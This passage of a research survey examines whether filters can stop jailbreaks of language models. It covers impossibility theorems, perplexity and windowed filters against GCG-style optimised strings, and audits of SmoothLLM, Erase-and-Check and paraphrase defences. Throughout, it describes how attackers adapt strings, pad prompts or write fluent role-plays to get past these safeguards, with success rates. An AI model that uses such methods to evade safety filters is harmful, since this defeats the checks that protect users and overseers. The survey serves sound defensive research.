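This assumption limits what the theorem implies for jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build if it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. An expert could usually recognise plainly written instructions for defeating a particular lock, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a filter couldn't. The theorem becomes relevant if the model hides the instructions in an innocent-looking answer and the recipient uses more computing time to extract them than the filter had available.

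### Why no checker can judge every program

Two years earlier, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had argued in *LLM Censorship* against filters that judge meaning. Some of their argument concerns computer programs. Language models often write these, and a company may want to block any that would act as malware. They apply Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

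No checker can determine for every program whether it would do harm. If one could, it would also reveal whether any harmless calculation finishes, because adding a harmful command to the end of the calculation creates a program that does harm only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for every program.

Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Any checker will give a wrong answer, or none, for some programs, but it may still be right about nearly all the programs that people write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, because the proof needs unlimited memory. They point to the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. In *Position*, a later version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues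 (2024) add that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably.

Another argument by Glukhov and colleagues does work for texts of limited length. Suppose the model can write its answer in a code that the user can decode but the filter can't. They count a coded answer as forbidden if the user can decode it into a forbidden text. For any innocent-looking answer, some code would turn a forbidden text into that answer. A filter that checks only the answer would therefore have to allow everything or nothing. However, the user normally has to specify the code in the prompt, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that this strict result does not hold for a filter that checks the prompt and the answer together.

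### Permitted pieces and a forbidden whole

A user can also ask for several things that each have an innocent use, then combine them into something harmful. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can be built from functions that are harmless separately. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov used a similar idea in his fiction, where several robots together poisoned a person through actions that each seemed innocent. A filter could judge every answer correctly and still not prevent the harm, because no single answer is forbidden.

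In the most extreme case, a filter allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". If the model cooperated, a user could still obtain a forbidden text one bit at a time. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 16,000 questions.

The user must know how the pieces fit together. Someone who asks for a text letter by letter gains nothing if they must already know which letters to ask for. The method is most useful when the pieces are hard to make and easy to assemble. A company can search a user's history for worrying combinations of questions, as with the account checks described earlier, but the user can spread them over several accounts or several companies' models.

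Glukhov and colleagues describe one way to get a guarantee, which is to accept only texts from a short, pre-approved list. An email assistant could offer fixed forms for scheduling a meeting or finding a message, with blanks for names and dates, and its designers could check every form in advance. They would still have to consider harmful combinations of forms, and the assistant would be much less useful than a normal chatbot. Like a naturalness test, this is a test of form, but it can offer a guarantee only because the list is short enough to check in full, and nobody could check every natural-sounding prompt.

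### How far the theorems reach

Ball and colleagues' theorem on filtering prompts doesn't show that any model now in use can be jailbroken. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress this in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the theorem's authors. The proof builds a new model around an ordinary one. The new model searches each prompt for a hidden request and obeys any it finds. Developers don't normally build models to do this, and an ordinary chatbot given the same prompt would just answer the innocent question in it. The theorem is therefore narrower than the conclusion Quanta Magazine drew from the work, that there always seems to be a way past a filter.

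Ball and colleagues describe the model's behaviour as contrived, but argue that an outside body might impose a filter on models it can't inspect. The filter would then have to work for every model, and in their view a single counterexample shows that no such filter exists. They add that a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network had also once seemed contrived, and thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. These are good reasons for a regulator not to rely on filters alone, but a company that trained its own model has less reason to worry, unless someone may have tampered with the training data to make the model respond to hidden signals. In small experiments by Ball and colleagues, many jailbreaks got past two real guard models, but this doesn't show that real models behave like the one in the proof.

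The theorem also applies only when the filter is far weaker than the model. If the model can do about *t* steps in sequence, the theorem covers filters that do far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. As a rough illustration, if ε were 0.5 and the model did a million steps, the theorem would cover filters that do well under 1,000. It wouldn't cover a filter that did 100,000, even though that is a tenth as many steps as the model.

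Companies use guard models that are much smaller than the models they protect, because large guards are slow and expensive. But it isn't clear that the difference is usually as large as the proof requires. Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources spent on safety must match or exceed those spent on capability. Their theorem on prompts doesn't support a claim that strong, because it leaves open whether a moderately weaker filter could work.

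The main theorem doesn't rule out a filter as strong as the model either. Marinov and Fitzgerald give three reasons for setting this case aside: a defender with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, would have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and couldn't tell, without knowing how the model works inside, whether attackers might fool it. A company that mostly trusts its model and distrusts only some users has less reason to set the case aside. It could sensibly pay for a second copy of the model to check prompts, although attackers might fool that copy too. Ball and colleagues have versions of the theorem that apply to stronger filters, but these versions require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

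The main theorem also does not cover defences that read the model's internal state. In the proof, the model must uncover the hidden request before following it, so classifiers that use internal activations might detect the request at that point. Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should have access to models' internals. Nobody has shown that classifiers of this kind would always work, and Glukhov and colleagues expect guarantees for them to be hard to establish.

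These theorems all concern worst cases, so they show that a filter can fail but not how often it will fail or how much effort an attacker would need. A filter that only increases that effort, which is all that Jain and colleagues ask for, could still be worth having. Positive guarantees are also limited, since some hold only for short strings added to a prompt.

The theorems also give no reason to prefer another external filter to a naturalness test. The harmful prompts in the proof use ordinary wording, so they pass a naturalness test, and their visible request is innocent, so they pass a meaning-based guard. An intent-based defence would also fail if the text were its only evidence, though proof of identity or account history might help. A separate theorem covers output filters when harm is hard to recognise. If the lack of a safety guarantee is a reason to reject naturalness tests, it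 is also a reason to reject these other filters. Choosing between them requires knowing how often each one fails against real attacks and how many innocent prompts it blocks.

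## Experiments with perplexity filters against optimised strings

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that adds a string of placeholder characters to a harmful request. It then repeatedly swaps the string's tokens, keeping the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The search doesn't reward readable text, so the finished string usually looks like scraps of code, punctuation and foreign words.

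Within months, two groups tested whether a perplexity filter could catch such strings, and it caught nearly all of them. Later researchers built searches that took the filter into account, and filtering worked much less well against the strings they found.

### The first tests

Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG for 50 hours on one graphics processor and produced 1,407 attack prompts from 67 harmful requests. They compared these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including conversations with GPT-4 and reading-comprehension questions. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Apart from those that still ended in placeholder exclamation marks, all scored above 200.

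A single cut-off still misclassified many prompts, because some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, such as a single word in the middle of a conversation. A GCG prompt can't be that short, because it contains a whole request followed by a long string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a second classifier on both perplexity and length, so it could flag a long prompt and accept a short one with the same perplexity.

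They compared the two methods with the F₂ score:

$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

Here *P* is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and *R* is the share of attacks that the filter flags. The formula gives more weight to *R*, so a filter that catches 95% of attacks and is correct in 80% of its flags scores 92%, while one with those figures swapped scores 83%. On prompts held back for testing, a cut-off of 1,000 scored 87.2% and the second classifier scored 94.2%.

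The second classifier caught 355 of the 359 real GCG prompts in the test, all produced by one program, but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks. Alon and Kamfonas didn't check whether the strings would have worked on any particular model, and they didn't test the filter against an attacker who knew about it.

Jain and colleagues generated GCG strings using two small open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on those two and three others. Their whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of the attack prompts on any model, and their windowed filter let through none.

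However, the strings clearly mattered on only two of the five models. They raised the share of harmful requests answered from 5% to 79% on Vicuna and from 31% to 96% on Guanaco. Falcon answered 78% of the requests without a string and 70% with one. Since the filter lets through every plain request in that collection, it can't make a model like Falcon any safer.

### An attacker who also wants low perplexity

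Jain and colleagues then optimised the strings for both compliance and low perplexity, using the weight α described earlier. With α at 0.1, the strings nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that setting, a harmful request was about as likely to succeed with the string as without it. At higher values of α, adding the string made the request less likely to succeed.

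Shorter strings worked better for the attacker. In a separate comparison at the same α, 10-token strings succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, while 20-token strings succeeded 32% of the time and passed 17% of the time. Jain and colleagues don't report the share that did both. If passing and succeeding were independent, that share would be about 17% for the 10-token strings and 5% for the 20-token strings.

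They found this encouraging because similar defences had already failed for images. Researchers had broken detectors for doctored pictures, even when the attacker couldn't inspect the detector. An attacker can change thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, which makes it easier to fool a classifier and a detector at once. In text, a token is either swapped or not, and a swap that helps with one aim often hurts the other. GCG also needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, so a defence that lengthened the search further might make it impractical.

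A very simple filter had held up against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked, which rarely happened with images. But it also flagged about one innocent prompt in ten, so Jain and colleagues didn't recommend using it alone. They also warned that the result depended on the weakness of the search programs available in 2023, which might or might not improve quickly.

### Hiding a string in ordinary text

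When a defence fails, it is often hard to tell whether its designers defined harm badly or attackers got round it. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, removed the first possibility by choosing an unambiguous rule that the model must never write the word "purple". They trained three small models until the models avoided the word on all 285 test questions, such as what colour you get by mixing red and blue.

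GCG strings undid this training almost completely. Adding a perplexity filter based on Alon and Kamfonas's work caught every string and restored the defence success rate to 100%. But when Kim and colleagues padded the prompts with ordinary, predictable text, the rate was only 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% for the three models. Almost all the padded prompts had a lower perplexity than any of the normal questions.

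Kim and colleagues conclude that no filter based on perplexity or length could have stopped this attack, but their experiment doesn't show that. If the attacks have lower perplexity than every normal question, a filter could catch them by flagging unusually low perplexity, and NVIDIA's check for long, predictable prompts does something similar. Such a check would wrongly flag more prompts from real users, who paste in emails and articles that are also long and predictable.

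The study also did not test windowed filters, which are designed to stop padding from hiding a string, so it provides strong evidence against whole-prompt filters but little evidence about windowed ones.

Two years later, *GhostPrompt* (2026) found the same weakness in a study of models that process images as well as text. A perplexity filter flagged almost every prompt that contained an optimised string. Diluting the string with repeated ordinary text lowered the perplexity, and the attack worked again.

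### A stronger search against a windowed filter

Boreiko and colleagues tested the windowed filter described earlier, which uses a table of token pairs, an eight-token window and a limit that passes 99.9% of natural text. They chose this design after trying several window sizes, and sequences of up to six tokens, on 95 GCG strings. None of the 95 got past the final version. Longer sequences worked less well than pairs because many normal sequences of several words never occur even in a huge collection of text.

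The experiments used five attack programs and 300 harmful requests against ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each attack was a single message, and every model had a system prompt telling it to be careful. Two of the programs, GCG and PRS, search for unreadable strings. PRS places the request inside a pre-made template, then changes tokens in a short string at random and keeps the changes that help.

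The other three programs are designed to produce readable text. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request over several rounds. AutoDAN evolves a readable introduction to the request, and BEAST extends the request with words to which a language model assigns high probability. The table gives the average success rate over the ten models.

| Attack program | Text it produces | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
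|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Unreadable string in a template | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| GCG | Unreadable string | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | Readable introduction | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | Rewritten request | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | Likely continuation | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

(The paper prints 0.09 for GCG with the filter, but that is the sum of the ten results. Their average is about 0.01.)

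The filter stopped almost all the unreadable strings when the attacker didn't adapt to it. Once PRS, the best attack, considered only strings that would pass, its success rate recovered to 0.82, only seven percentage points below its rate without the filter. Boreiko and colleagues think the low success rates in Jain and colleagues' adaptive test had given people a false sense of security.

The filter reduced the attack's success much more on some models than on others. The success rate of PRS fell from 0.82 to 0.63 on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on Llama 3.1. The table of pairs helps explain the difference. On Llama 2, the original strings relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the text used to build the table, so the search had to find quite different strings to pass the filter. On Llama 3.1, the original strings already used more common pairs.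 Boreiko and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.1's developers had trained it to resist gibberish, which would have pushed the search towards more natural text even without a filter.

The adapted strings still look like gibberish to a person. On Llama 2, their median score on the table of pairs fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit of 38,276, so the search made them only as natural as the filter required. A limit that accepts 99.9% of natural text has to allow for surnames, chemical formulas and typing errors, which left it loose enough for PRS to find a working string. This filter never forced attackers to write fluently, so its weak result doesn't show what would happen if a filter could.

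### Stricter limits and neural scores

In a test on Llama 2 with 50 of the requests, Boreiko and colleagues lowered the limit so that 95% of natural text passed instead of 99.9%. PRS then had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate. This was a much bigger reduction than in the main experiment, but the stricter filter rejects one stretch of natural text in twenty, which they accept might be too many in practice.

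The 25% also applies only to Llama 2, the model on which the search ran. For each of the 50 requests, Boreiko and colleagues took the most promising string from Llama 2 and tried it on larger models, including GPT-4o. Success rates stayed high on most of these models, even with strings made under the stricter limits, and were higher than the Llama 2 results would suggest. An attacker who can barely break a small model under a strict filter may therefore still find strings that break a larger one.

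A neural language model can also score prompts. In a second test on the same 50 requests, Llama 2 scored the prompts itself, and PRS searched for strings that would pass. PRS succeeded 90% of the time with no filter, and 62% of the time with either the table of pairs or the neural windowed filter. The strings that beat the neural windowed filter all passed a neural whole-prompt filter too, so the success rate against that filter was also 62%.

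The filters differed in how much computation they added to the attack. The typical search took about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations with no filter, 5.2 × 10¹⁶ with the table and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ with the neural filter. On a processor that does 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 6 minutes, 9 minutes and 39 minutes. Jain and colleagues count extra computation as protection, and by that standard the neural filter is clearly better. But 39 minutes isn't much of an obstacle when many people can copy the resulting string.

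The adapted strings were also specific to the filter. Those that passed the table had a median windowed perplexity of about 56,000 under Llama 2, far above the neural filter's limit of 5,000, so most would probably have failed that filter. A defender could make old strings useless by running both filters, at least until someone searched for strings that pass both. Boreiko and colleagues didn't test the combination.

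### Are fluent attacks weaker?

The three programs that aim for readable text had little trouble with the filter, which fits the usual objection to naturalness tests, that an attacker can simply write fluently. But these programs weren't very good at jailbreaking models. Their average success rates after adaptation were between 0.10 and 0.19, against 0.82 for PRS. If these five programs were the only ways to attack a model, a filter that actually forced attackers to write fluently would reduce the best attacker's success rate from 0.89 to about 0.2.

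In this experiment, an attacker who could no longer use PRS and switched to PAIR would have lost most of their success. This seriously weakens the claim that fluent attacks make a filter pointless, because that claim assumes a fluent attack is about as easy and effective as the one it replaces.

The readable attacks did much better, though, on models with weaker safety training. PAIR succeeded 51% of the time on Starling, compared with 2% to 15% on the Llama models. The comparison is also not purely between readable and unreadable text, because PRS got some help from its template, and the experiment doesn't show how well the template would have worked without the optimised string. The experiment also leaves out human attackers and conversations of several messages.

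PAIR and AutoDAN had another handicap, because both relied on Mixtral, an open model from 2023, to write their text. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that the success of such attacks depends on how capable the attacking model is compared with its target. It measures capability by the share of questions each model gets right on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For a typical target, the attack success rate, ASR, follows

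$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}=1.73\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}\right)-0.79$$

where *a* is the attacker's score and *t* is the target's. If both models score 50%, the predicted success rate is 31%. If the attacker scores 70% and the target 50%, it is 66%, and if the scores are the other way round it is 9%. The same rewriting method can therefore look feeble or dangerous depending on which model does the writing. A result obtained with Mixtral says little about an attacker with a much better model.

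Researchers have also found better ways to write fluent attacks. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) used a diffusion language model to generate readable prompts, and compared them with GCG and other methods on 100 harmful requests. Against each of three ordinary open models, the new prompts succeeded on all 100 requests, while GCG succeeded on 70 to 97. Against three versions of Llama 3 specially trained to resist attacks, the new prompts succeeded on 88 to 100 requests and GCG on 1 to 20.

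The new method had 2,000 attempts at each request on these models, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked, which makes the totals look very high. The comparison on ChatGPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, was more even because every method got 100 attempts per request. The readable prompts succeeded on 53% of requests and GCG strings on 4%. The GCG strings were found by searching on another model and then tried on ChatGPT-5. Most people would have to attack a commercial system this way.

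The perplexity of the new prompts was similar to that of ordinary conversation. The researchers didn't run a filter, but one that accepted ordinary conversation would probably have accepted most of these prompts. PAIR did worse than GCG on the three ordinary models in this study, as it did in the experiment by Boreiko and colleagues. Fluent attacks were weak in their experiment because the programs that wrote them were weak. Now that a better program exists, a filter that forces attackers to write fluently weakens their attacks much less.

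### Newer tests

Most newer attack studies test a perplexity filter among several defences. The filter fairly consistently blocks GCG strings and lets readable prompts through. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled the prompts from four attack methods and removed the tenth with the highest perplexity, which left 424 GCG prompts and 1,040 from each of the three more fluent methods. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a filter based on GPT-2 made no difference to the success of fluent attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. PAIR, for example, succeeded 57% of the time with or without the filter. A perplexity detector in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreaks.

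Programs that search for strings have also improved. *TASO* (2025) alternates between improving a template and improving a string. With a perplexity limit of 400, it still succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 2, while GCG's success rate fell to 0%. Its prompts were more predictable than those of string-only methods but less predictable than those of template-only methods.

These tests mostly pit a filter against attacks it was never likely to catch. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested strings optimised by a program that also tried to keep them readable, which is harder for both the attacker and the filter. They collected 1,012 attack prompts from five programs, all of which except GCG try to produce fluent text. For comparison they chose 1,012 innocent prompts with about the same range of perplexity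 as the fluent attacks, so a whole-prompt filter did no better than chance, as they had intended.

Windowed perplexity did much better. Its F₁ score, which unlike F₂ gives equal weight to catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, was between 0.74 and 0.83 with the best window for each of six open models. So even strings designed to be fluent often contain a short stretch that is unusually hard to predict.

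Alshaalan and Rodrigues then replaced the window with a running total:

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)$$

$Z_t$ measures how uncertain the model is about the next token at position *t*, compared with its usual uncertainty on the system prompt. The constant *k*, which was 0 in the main tests, sets how much extra uncertainty the detector ignores. The detector flags the prompt if *W* reaches a limit.

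Suppose the limit is 6. If one token has a *Z* of 4 and the next two each have a *Z* of −2, the total rises to 4 and falls back to 0, so the detector doesn't flag the prompt. If ten tokens in a row each have a *Z* of 0.8, the total reaches 6.4 at the eighth and the detector flags the prompt, although no single token was very unusual. The detector is therefore suited to fluent strings, which tend to be slightly odd for a long stretch.

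The running total scored between 0.77 and 0.85, slightly better than the best window on every model, though the difference was negligible on one. On Llama 2, its score rose from 0.82 to 0.87 when it added up how surprising each token was instead of how uncertain the model was. Perplexity contained useful information, some of which a fixed window discarded.

These results suggest that a test of form can still detect strings that a program has optimised for fluency. But none of the attack programs was designed to keep the running total low, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect that attackers could do this. The evaluation also covered only strings added to the end of a request. A prompt written from beginning to end by a person or a language model may have no change partway through for the test to detect.

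That matters for how they propose to use the detector. They suggest running it on every prompt and sending only the suspicious ones to Llama Guard, a meaning-based guard that is more expensive to run. In their test, this saved about a fifth of the calls to the guard without making detection worse. But all the attacks in that test contained optimised strings. A harmful request in plain English might not look suspicious enough to reach the guard, which is the check most likely to catch it. It would be safer to send every prompt to the guard and treat the detector's result as additional evidence.

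The newest model Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested was Qwen2.5, from 2024. None of these 2026 studies ran an adaptive search against a windowed filter on a leading 2026 model. The best evidence about an attacker who knows such a filter still comes from Boreiko and colleagues, who experimented on much smaller models and found that some of the resulting strings also worked on GPT-4o.

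## An audit of prompt defences with fluent harmful requests

Like perplexity filters, some other defences were designed with optimised strings in mind. They alter or delete part of a prompt to try to break the string that makes the model comply. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested six defences, including a perplexity filter, against jailbreaks in fluent English. None of the five that dealt with single messages gave consistent protection. The researchers argue that each defence relies on an assumption about attacks that isn't true of fluent requests.

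### Defences that try to break the string

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed in *SmoothLLM* that a GCG string usually stops working if a tenth of its characters are changed. Their defence therefore makes several copies of the prompt, often ten, and changes characters at random throughout each one, which disrupts the string without having to locate it. The model answers every copy, a separate check classifies each answer as harmful or not, and the defence returns an answer that agrees with the majority. With more than six copies and random swaps, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2.

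*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes Erase-and-Check, a defence that tries to delete the adversarial string. It removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. A safety classifier checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the defence blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. If an attacker adds 15 tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request, removing 15 tokens leaves the original request, which the classifier will probably recognise as harmful.

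Two more defences rewrite the prompt. Self-denoising hides random tokens and asks the model to fill the gaps with fluent text, which should turn gibberish into more ordinary text. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, proposed paraphrase-and-vote. The model rewrites the prompt in several ways from a set of seven, such as correcting the spelling, changing the tense, translating or summarising. Both defences then take a vote over the copies, as SmoothLLM does.

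Ji and colleagues also had fluent attacks in mind. They argue that a summary can remove the fictional setting that misleads a model. But in one of their examples, the summary drops the claim that crime is legal in the story's world and keeps the fictional character and the request for instructions.

### What the guarantees require

SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check both come with mathematical guarantees, which hold only under certain conditions. Robey and colleagues call a string *k*-unstable if it stops working as soon as *k* or more of its characters change. For such a string, the probability that SmoothLLM stops the attack is

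$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

where *N* is the number of copies and α is the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The sum is the probability that at least half of the copies fail.

With ten copies, voting has a 99.4% chance of stopping the attack when α is 0.8, but only about a 3% chance when α is 0.2. Voting therefore helps when the attack fails on most altered copies and hurts when it succeeds on most of them. Stopping 95% of attacks requires an α of about 0.7.

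The value of α depends on how many of the changes are in the string. The average GCG prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, including the string's 95. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If five changes are enough to break the string, the attack fails on nearly every copy.

Now suppose the prompt is a long role-play in ordinary English. At the same rate, about four in ten five-letter words would contain a wrong character, but a reader could still follow the story and understand the request. If breaking the attack takes more changes than SmoothLLM makes, α is zero and the formula guarantees no protection.

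Even GCG strings meet the condition only approximately. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how quickly attacks fail as more characters change. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 is

$$\text{success rate}=0.165\,e^{-0.112k}+0.043$$

This gives about 21% with no changes and 10% after ten, and never falls below 4%, whereas the figure for a *k*-unstable string would drop to zero. They therefore propose a weaker guarantee that allows an attack to survive *k* changes with some small probability. They also note that PAIR's readable prompts tolerate more changes than GCG strings.

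For Erase-and-Check, the guarantee concerns a harmful request *r* followed by any added text *s* of at most *d* tokens:

$$\Pr[\text{defence blocks } r+s]\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{classifier flags } r]$$

With Llama 2 as the classifier, the right-hand side was 92% on the requests in AdvBench. The guarantee covers fluent endings as well as gibberish, provided that deleting the ending leaves a request the classifier recognises as harmful. In a typical role-play jailbreak, the story comes first and the harmful question last, so deleting the ending removes the question and leaves the story.

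Kumar and colleagues also describe a version of the defence that deletes a block from anywhere in the prompt, which could remove the story and leave a plain question. But the prompts in the audit averaged about 396 tokens, and deleting every possible block of up to 350 tokens from a prompt of that length would produce about 78,000 shortened prompts to check. Kumar and colleagues tested blocks of at most 30 tokens. Deleting a block would not help if the request were disguised throughout the story.

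### Results on six models

*Breaking the Assumptions* used 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit and GitHub, and some the researchers wrote themselves. Most asked for harmful help through a role-play, an invented persona or a hypothetical situation. The researchers ran them locally on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, without the moderation a company would add to its own service. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked a subset of its judgements.

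Before inspecting the data, the researchers wrote down the pattern each defence should produce if its assumption was false. For Erase-and-Check, they predicted that deleting more text would make no difference. The study produced 13,800 records, counting every setting and the multi-message tests. The table shows the attack success rates for single messages, in per cent.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoising | Paraphrase-and-vote | Perplexity filter |
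|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

No defence moved the average by more than 2.67 percentage points. Erase-and-Check had the same success rate, 13.16%, whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as the researchers had predicted. At the 50% setting, it removed 198 tokens on average. For each prompt, the shortened versions either all counted as safe or all counted as unsafe, so no deletion exposed a previously hidden harmful request. The perplexity detector, which used a 10-token window and five thresholds, flagged nothing in its 3,000 records.

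SmoothLLM seemed to make Phi-4 less safe, raising the success rate of harmful requests from 24% to 38%. The researchers suspect that random typos leave the request intact but disturb the surface wording that the model has learned to refuse. A model that was already close to complying might then comply, though one with strong safety training would still refuse. They predict that more typos would make the problem worse, but they tested only one typo rate.

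The sixth defence, a monitor that follows whole conversations, missed 88% of the successful attacks that spread a request over several messages.

### Weaknesses in the study

The study defines its attacks as fluent text with perplexity in the range of ordinary writing, so a detector of unusual perplexity was almost certain to miss them. The result confirms Alon and Kamfonas's earlier finding that such a filter misses fluent jailbreaks, but it can't show what share of real jailbreaks are fluent.

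Four of the six models refused every request without any defence, so on those models a defence could only leave the attack success rate at zero or appear to raise it. Including them in the average also makes improvements look small, since a defence that stopped every attack on Phi-4 would lower the six-model average by only four points. The four models may have refused because their developers had trained them on well-known public jailbreaks, in which case new jailbreaks might work better.

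On Phi-4 and Granite alone, the average success rate was 40% with no defence, 43.5% with SmoothLLM, 47.25% with paraphrase-and-vote, 32% with self-denoising and 31.5% with Erase-and-Check. It was also 31.5% with the perplexity filter, even though the filter's detector never flagged a prompt.

A separate rule based on token ratios may explain that drop. It filtered 803 of the 3,000 records (26.76%) in the perplexity test. Blocking that share of prompts at random would have reduced the average for Phi-4 and Granite from 40% to about 29%, close to the measured figure. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity.

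Success rates rose on other models, from 0% to 5% for Gemma in the perplexity test and from 0% to 11% for DeepSeek-R1 with Erase-and-Check. A rule that only blocks prompts can't cause such increases, and Erase-and-Check, as Kumar and colleagues designed it, either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged. The increases must have another cause, such as chance differences between runs, mistakes by the judge or a different implementation.

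DeepSeek's unexplained 11-point rise casts doubt on the Phi-4 result. Whatever caused it could also have contributed to Phi-4's 14-point rise under SmoothLLM. By the statistical test the researchers used, DeepSeek's rise is stronger evidence of a real difference (p < 0.001) than Phi-4's (p ≈ 0.03). The study also made 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number, and chance alone could produce about one result as strong as Phi-4's.

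SmoothLLM also makes replies harder to judge. Robey and colleagues found that models often replied to heavily altered prompts by calling them a series of unrelated words and symbols, and that several judges count such replies as jailbreaks. The audit's human checks make a large error less likely, but they covered only some of the answers.

The Erase-and-Check results are also puzzling. In 283 of the method's 1,800 records, the study counts every shortened version of the prompt as unsafe, yet 91 of those records were successful jailbreaks. The original rule blocks a prompt if even one version is flagged. If "unsafe" means that the classifier flagged the version, a correct implementation would have blocked all 91, and the jailbreak success rate would have been about 8% instead of 13.16%.

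On single messages, self-denoising halved the success rate on Granite from 56% to 28% (p < 0.001). This effect was twice as large as Phi-4's rise under SmoothLLM, which the researchers describe as the largest. They treat Granite's improvement as noise, partly because Phi-4 got worse under self-denoising, but Phi-4's change was not statistically significant. Self-denoising may have given Granite some real protection, although 43 of its 600 conversations ended in software errors.

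The attackers in the study didn't know which defence they faced and didn't adapt to it. This matters more for the good results than for the bad ones. A defence that can't stop a jailbreak copied from Reddit is unlikely to stop an attacker who has studied it, but Granite's improvement might disappear if attackers adapted.

None of this affects the argument about guarantees, because it doesn't depend on the measured success rates. Neither guarantee applies to a long jailbreak that still works after small edits and contains no plain request once its ending is removed. The difference between models is also too large to be noise. For single messages, choosing Qwen instead of Granite would have helped far more than adding any of the five defences. The evidence that defences make models less safe is much weaker.

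### Comparisons that agree and disagree

*SoK*, a 2025 comparison of jailbreak guardrails, tested some of the same defences on Llama 3 against nine kinds of attack. The perplexity filter accepted 62% of the GCG prompts and every prompt from the other eight. One of those eight was a random sample of 1,000 jailbreaks from a collection of prompts that people had used in the wild. The researchers didn't choose these for their fluency, so the result avoids the audit's circular definition and is better evidence that a whole-prompt perplexity filter misses the jailbreaks people use.

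In the same comparison, the apparent support for the claim that SmoothLLM can do harm comes from one multi-message attack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3% with the defence. That attack accounts for the whole increase in the average success rate, from 23.7% to 30.3%. Without it, the average fell slightly, from 23.8% to 23.0%.

On the 1,000 jailbreaks from the wild, however, SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 7.8% to 11.5%. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase in a sample that large (p ≈ 0.005 by the test used in the audit). Confused replies are also unlikely to explain it, because an answer counted as a success only if the judge gave it the top score for harmfulness and detail. This result supports the suspicion raised in the audit about SmoothLLM better than the Phi-4 result does, though the increase is much smaller.

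*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports quite different results with PAIR, whose prompts are also fluent. The next table gives PAIR's success rate (%) against Vicuna. In the second column, PAIR attacked the defended model directly and could adjust its prompts to the defence.

| Defence | Prompts made for the undefended model | Prompts adapted to the defence |
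|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | – |
| Perplexity filter | 96 | 98 |
| SmoothLLM | 52 | 60 |
| Paraphrase-and-vote, random rewrites | 42 | 48 |
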